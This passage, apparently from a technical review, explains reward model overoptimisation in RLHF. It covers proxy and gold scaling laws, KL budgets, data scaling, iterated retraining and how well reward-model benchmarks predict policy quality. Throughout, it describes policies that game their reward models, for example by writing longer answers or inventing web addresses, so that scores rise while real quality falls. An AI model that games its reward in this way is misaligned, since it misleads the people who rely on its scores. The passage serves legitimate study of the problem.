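The scores from the reward model used to train the policy and from the held-out reward model rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the held-out one, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to the half of the data used to train the first model.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. The researchers trained policies of seven sizes, first against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and then against reward models of the policies' own sizes. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a held-out 52-billion-parameter model. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of size, since two 52-billion-parameter models probably share more mistakes with each other than with a small one.

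*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar difference and gives response length as a likely reason. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses when the reward model had 7 billion parameters. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths were much more stable, and the policy did better on Arena-Hard after scores were corrected for style. This fits the earlier evidence from WorldPM that larger models rely less on length, a crude cue that a policy can exploit very easily.

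The split test can't detect mistakes that both reward models share. The two halves of Anthropic's data came from the same workers, and both reward models had the same kind of pretraining. Both halves would reflect the workers' preference for web addresses, for example, so a policy that invented addresses would score well on both models. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also capped responses at 32 tokens in these experiments, which left the policy little room to raise its score by writing longer responses.

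### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the divergence.

A small example shows why. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher:

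| Probability of A | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 |

Doubling a small shift toward A doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence grows with the square of the shift because it is at its minimum at the starting model. The reward grows in direct proportion to the shift because nobody had optimised the starting model for reward, so there was no reason for it to be at a peak.

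Policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model had roughly parallel lines. Bai and colleagues suggest that a developer could therefore predict a large policy's reward from its starting score and a cheap training run with a small policy. They also speculate that the line is straight while the policy concentrates on behaviour it was already capable of, and that a departure from the line might mean it is learning a new skill.

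### When real quality peaks

The straight line describes the reward model's score, which can keep rising after real quality starts to fall. To measure both, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

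The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the distance and the gain at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that they are harder to exploit.

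Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and its predictions then held up to N = 60,000. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this extended the tested range of divergence from about 6 to about 10.

Errors in the proxy can keep the gold score below what the proxy predicts in two ways. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, choosing the highest score partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high. The gold score then rises less than predicted, but under ordinary assumptions about the noise it does not fall. A fall requires errors that grow as the responses move away from the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a policy can keep lengthening its answers well past the point where that helps.

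Several other results from these experiments affect how developers train:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.
- Four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so a stronger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner.
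- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it.

The last result may help explain how developers could use such different penalties without obvious harm, since they can also limit divergence by training for less time. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

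Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements, the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. A quadratic curve in d had a similar error, so the exact formula is uncertain.

### How much more preference data helps

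Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one:

largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(pM)])

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among responses, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

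The formula comes from treating alignment as choosing the best item from a list. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n responses is typically about σ × √(2 log n) above average. Both the KL budget and the comparison data limit n. Picking the best of n takes a KL divergence of about log n, so a budget of K allows an n of roughly e^K. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The smaller limit determines the gain. This also gives a second explanation for why the gain grows with the square root of KL, and unlike Anthropic's, it doesn't assume that the policy changes only slightly.

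By this formula, a developer should raise the divergence budget by as much as log M increases, so ten times as much data would justify an increase of about 2.3. The formula can't be used to set the initial budget, because p is an idealised quantity that nobody has measured.

To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They then fitted straight lines to four functions of M. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the share of variation explained (R²) was:

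| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, since each fit uses only ten models and the two curves look alike over this range. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the fits without noise, and those with noise explain about 95% to 96%.

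Either way, the returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling the data from there would raise it by less than 3%.

The curve could partly measure the benefit of more prompts rather than more comparisons, though, because every prompt in the experiment contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Aouad and colleagues also tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training, but they didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels.

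### Why people were less impressed than predicted

Gold models can't reveal how people would respond. At Anthropic, crowdworkers compared versions of the online policy from different points in its training, and Bai and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from their choices. The ratings rose considerably, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted. The researchers give three reasons:

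1. The conversations were different. The predictions came from single responses added to existing conversations, but in the crowdworkers' tests the competing policies had written the assistant's side of the whole conversation.
2. Score gaps may not add up. If one policy is 2 points ahead of another, which is 2 points ahead of a third, the scores imply a gap of 4 and a win rate of 98%. People may prefer the best policy to the worst less strongly than that, even if both smaller gaps are right.
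3. The policy may have found responses that the reward model overrates.

To separate these causes, the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' actual conversations. This removed a significant part of the discrepancy, so the change in conversations was an important cause. They then recalculated the Elo ratings using only the reward model's choice of winner in each comparison. The result barely changed, which suggests that oversized score gaps were not a major cause.

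The reward model's picks still disagreed with people's choices. Much of this is probably because the policy exploited the reward model's errors, but some may be because people choose partly at random. That randomness pulls win rates toward 50%, whereas a reward model always picks the same winner from a given pair.

### Retraining on the policy's new responses

Anthropic retrained its reward model each week on responses from the latest policies, which added examples of high-scoring text that the original data lacked. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data diverse.

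The policies from this process were better, but their reward model had also trained on more data. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on datasets of similar size. One used about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base batch, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data model, so the improvement came from better data. However, a third of the mixture came from best-of-N responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the online policies' responses.

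Gao and colleagues' formula predicts how much retraining should help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the extra gain is:

β × d × log k

Two rounds add 0.69βd and four rounds add 1.39βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also implies that retraining corrects only the errors that grow with distance and leaves the loss from random noise unchanged.

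Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation shrank but never disappeared, and most versions of the method gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked far better than training it on only the latest data. Restarting the policy from the supervised model was safer than continuing from the previous round, because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. Their reward models had at most 160 million parameters, so larger ones might need fewer rounds.

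*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls fully retraining the reward model at every iteration computationally prohibitive, and instead trains a small component that gives it access to the policy's current hidden states. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step, using groups of the policy's own responses. Both methods help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy's text, but without new human judgements they have no obvious way to correct a preference that was wrong from the start.

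### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Developers often choose reward models by their benchmark accuracy, which is a good guide for best-of-N but a poor one for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. For best-of-N, it used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses per prompt, on prompts from seven other benchmarks. A model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected.

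One experiment used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models. The starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter supervised version of Tülu 3, averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good ones. Those policies roughly matched the 60.3 average that DPO reached with the same preference data.

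Even a high-scoring reward model can fail if it doesn't match the policy. When Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 policies with reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, results dropped sharply, even though both models come from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model. A mismatch isn't always harmful, however. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, WorldPM, which is built on Qwen, improved policies based on Llama and InternLM.

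Accuracy can mislead partly because it ignores the size of the score gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's mean reward. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 orders them correctly, but the variance is only 0.0001. Scores of 1 and 0 would give the same order with a variance of 0.25.

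Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance falls, at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. With low variance, PPO and similar algorithms have almost no signal about which responses to make more likely. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix the example above, so the researchers put every reward model on a common scale in their experiments. Rescaling doesn't help if a reward model clearly separates excellent responses from terrible ones but barely distinguishes between the responses the policy actually writes.

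They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained reward models on different proportions of the policy's own responses, and made one more by compressing the gold model's score gaps without changing its rankings:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
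| half on the policy's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| none on the policy's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| gold model with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, optimising against one of the imperfect models raised the gold score faster than optimising against the gold score itself. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

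The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the experiment had few reward models and one was designed as an extreme case. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the imperfect models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce a higher gold score. Which of four public reward models worked best also depended on the policy.

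Some ranking errors can help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a prompt whose best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy is at first much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, training on the true values makes it concentrate on the mediocre response and then stall. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 leads the policy to the best one sooner. Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes, make almost no difference.

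Shang and colleagues used this to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't penalise a ranking error if the rejected responses still score below the policy's average, since training won't make those responses more likely. They trained four policies against 13 reward models, and the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

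*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found the same weakness in the original RewardBench. Among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting policies. A single accuracy figure also may not show which mistakes a model makes. The two caption-trained heads, for example, tied on one benchmark but had different strengths on another.

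Generative reward models explain their verdicts in writing, so their reasoning can be checked as well as their choices. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of these models in choosing the right response on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies. Most of the models scored between 73% and 76%. A measure that also checked whether the model's reasons were sound predicted policy quality much better. A model can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and a policy trained on that model's verdicts may learn to produce responses of that length without making them good.
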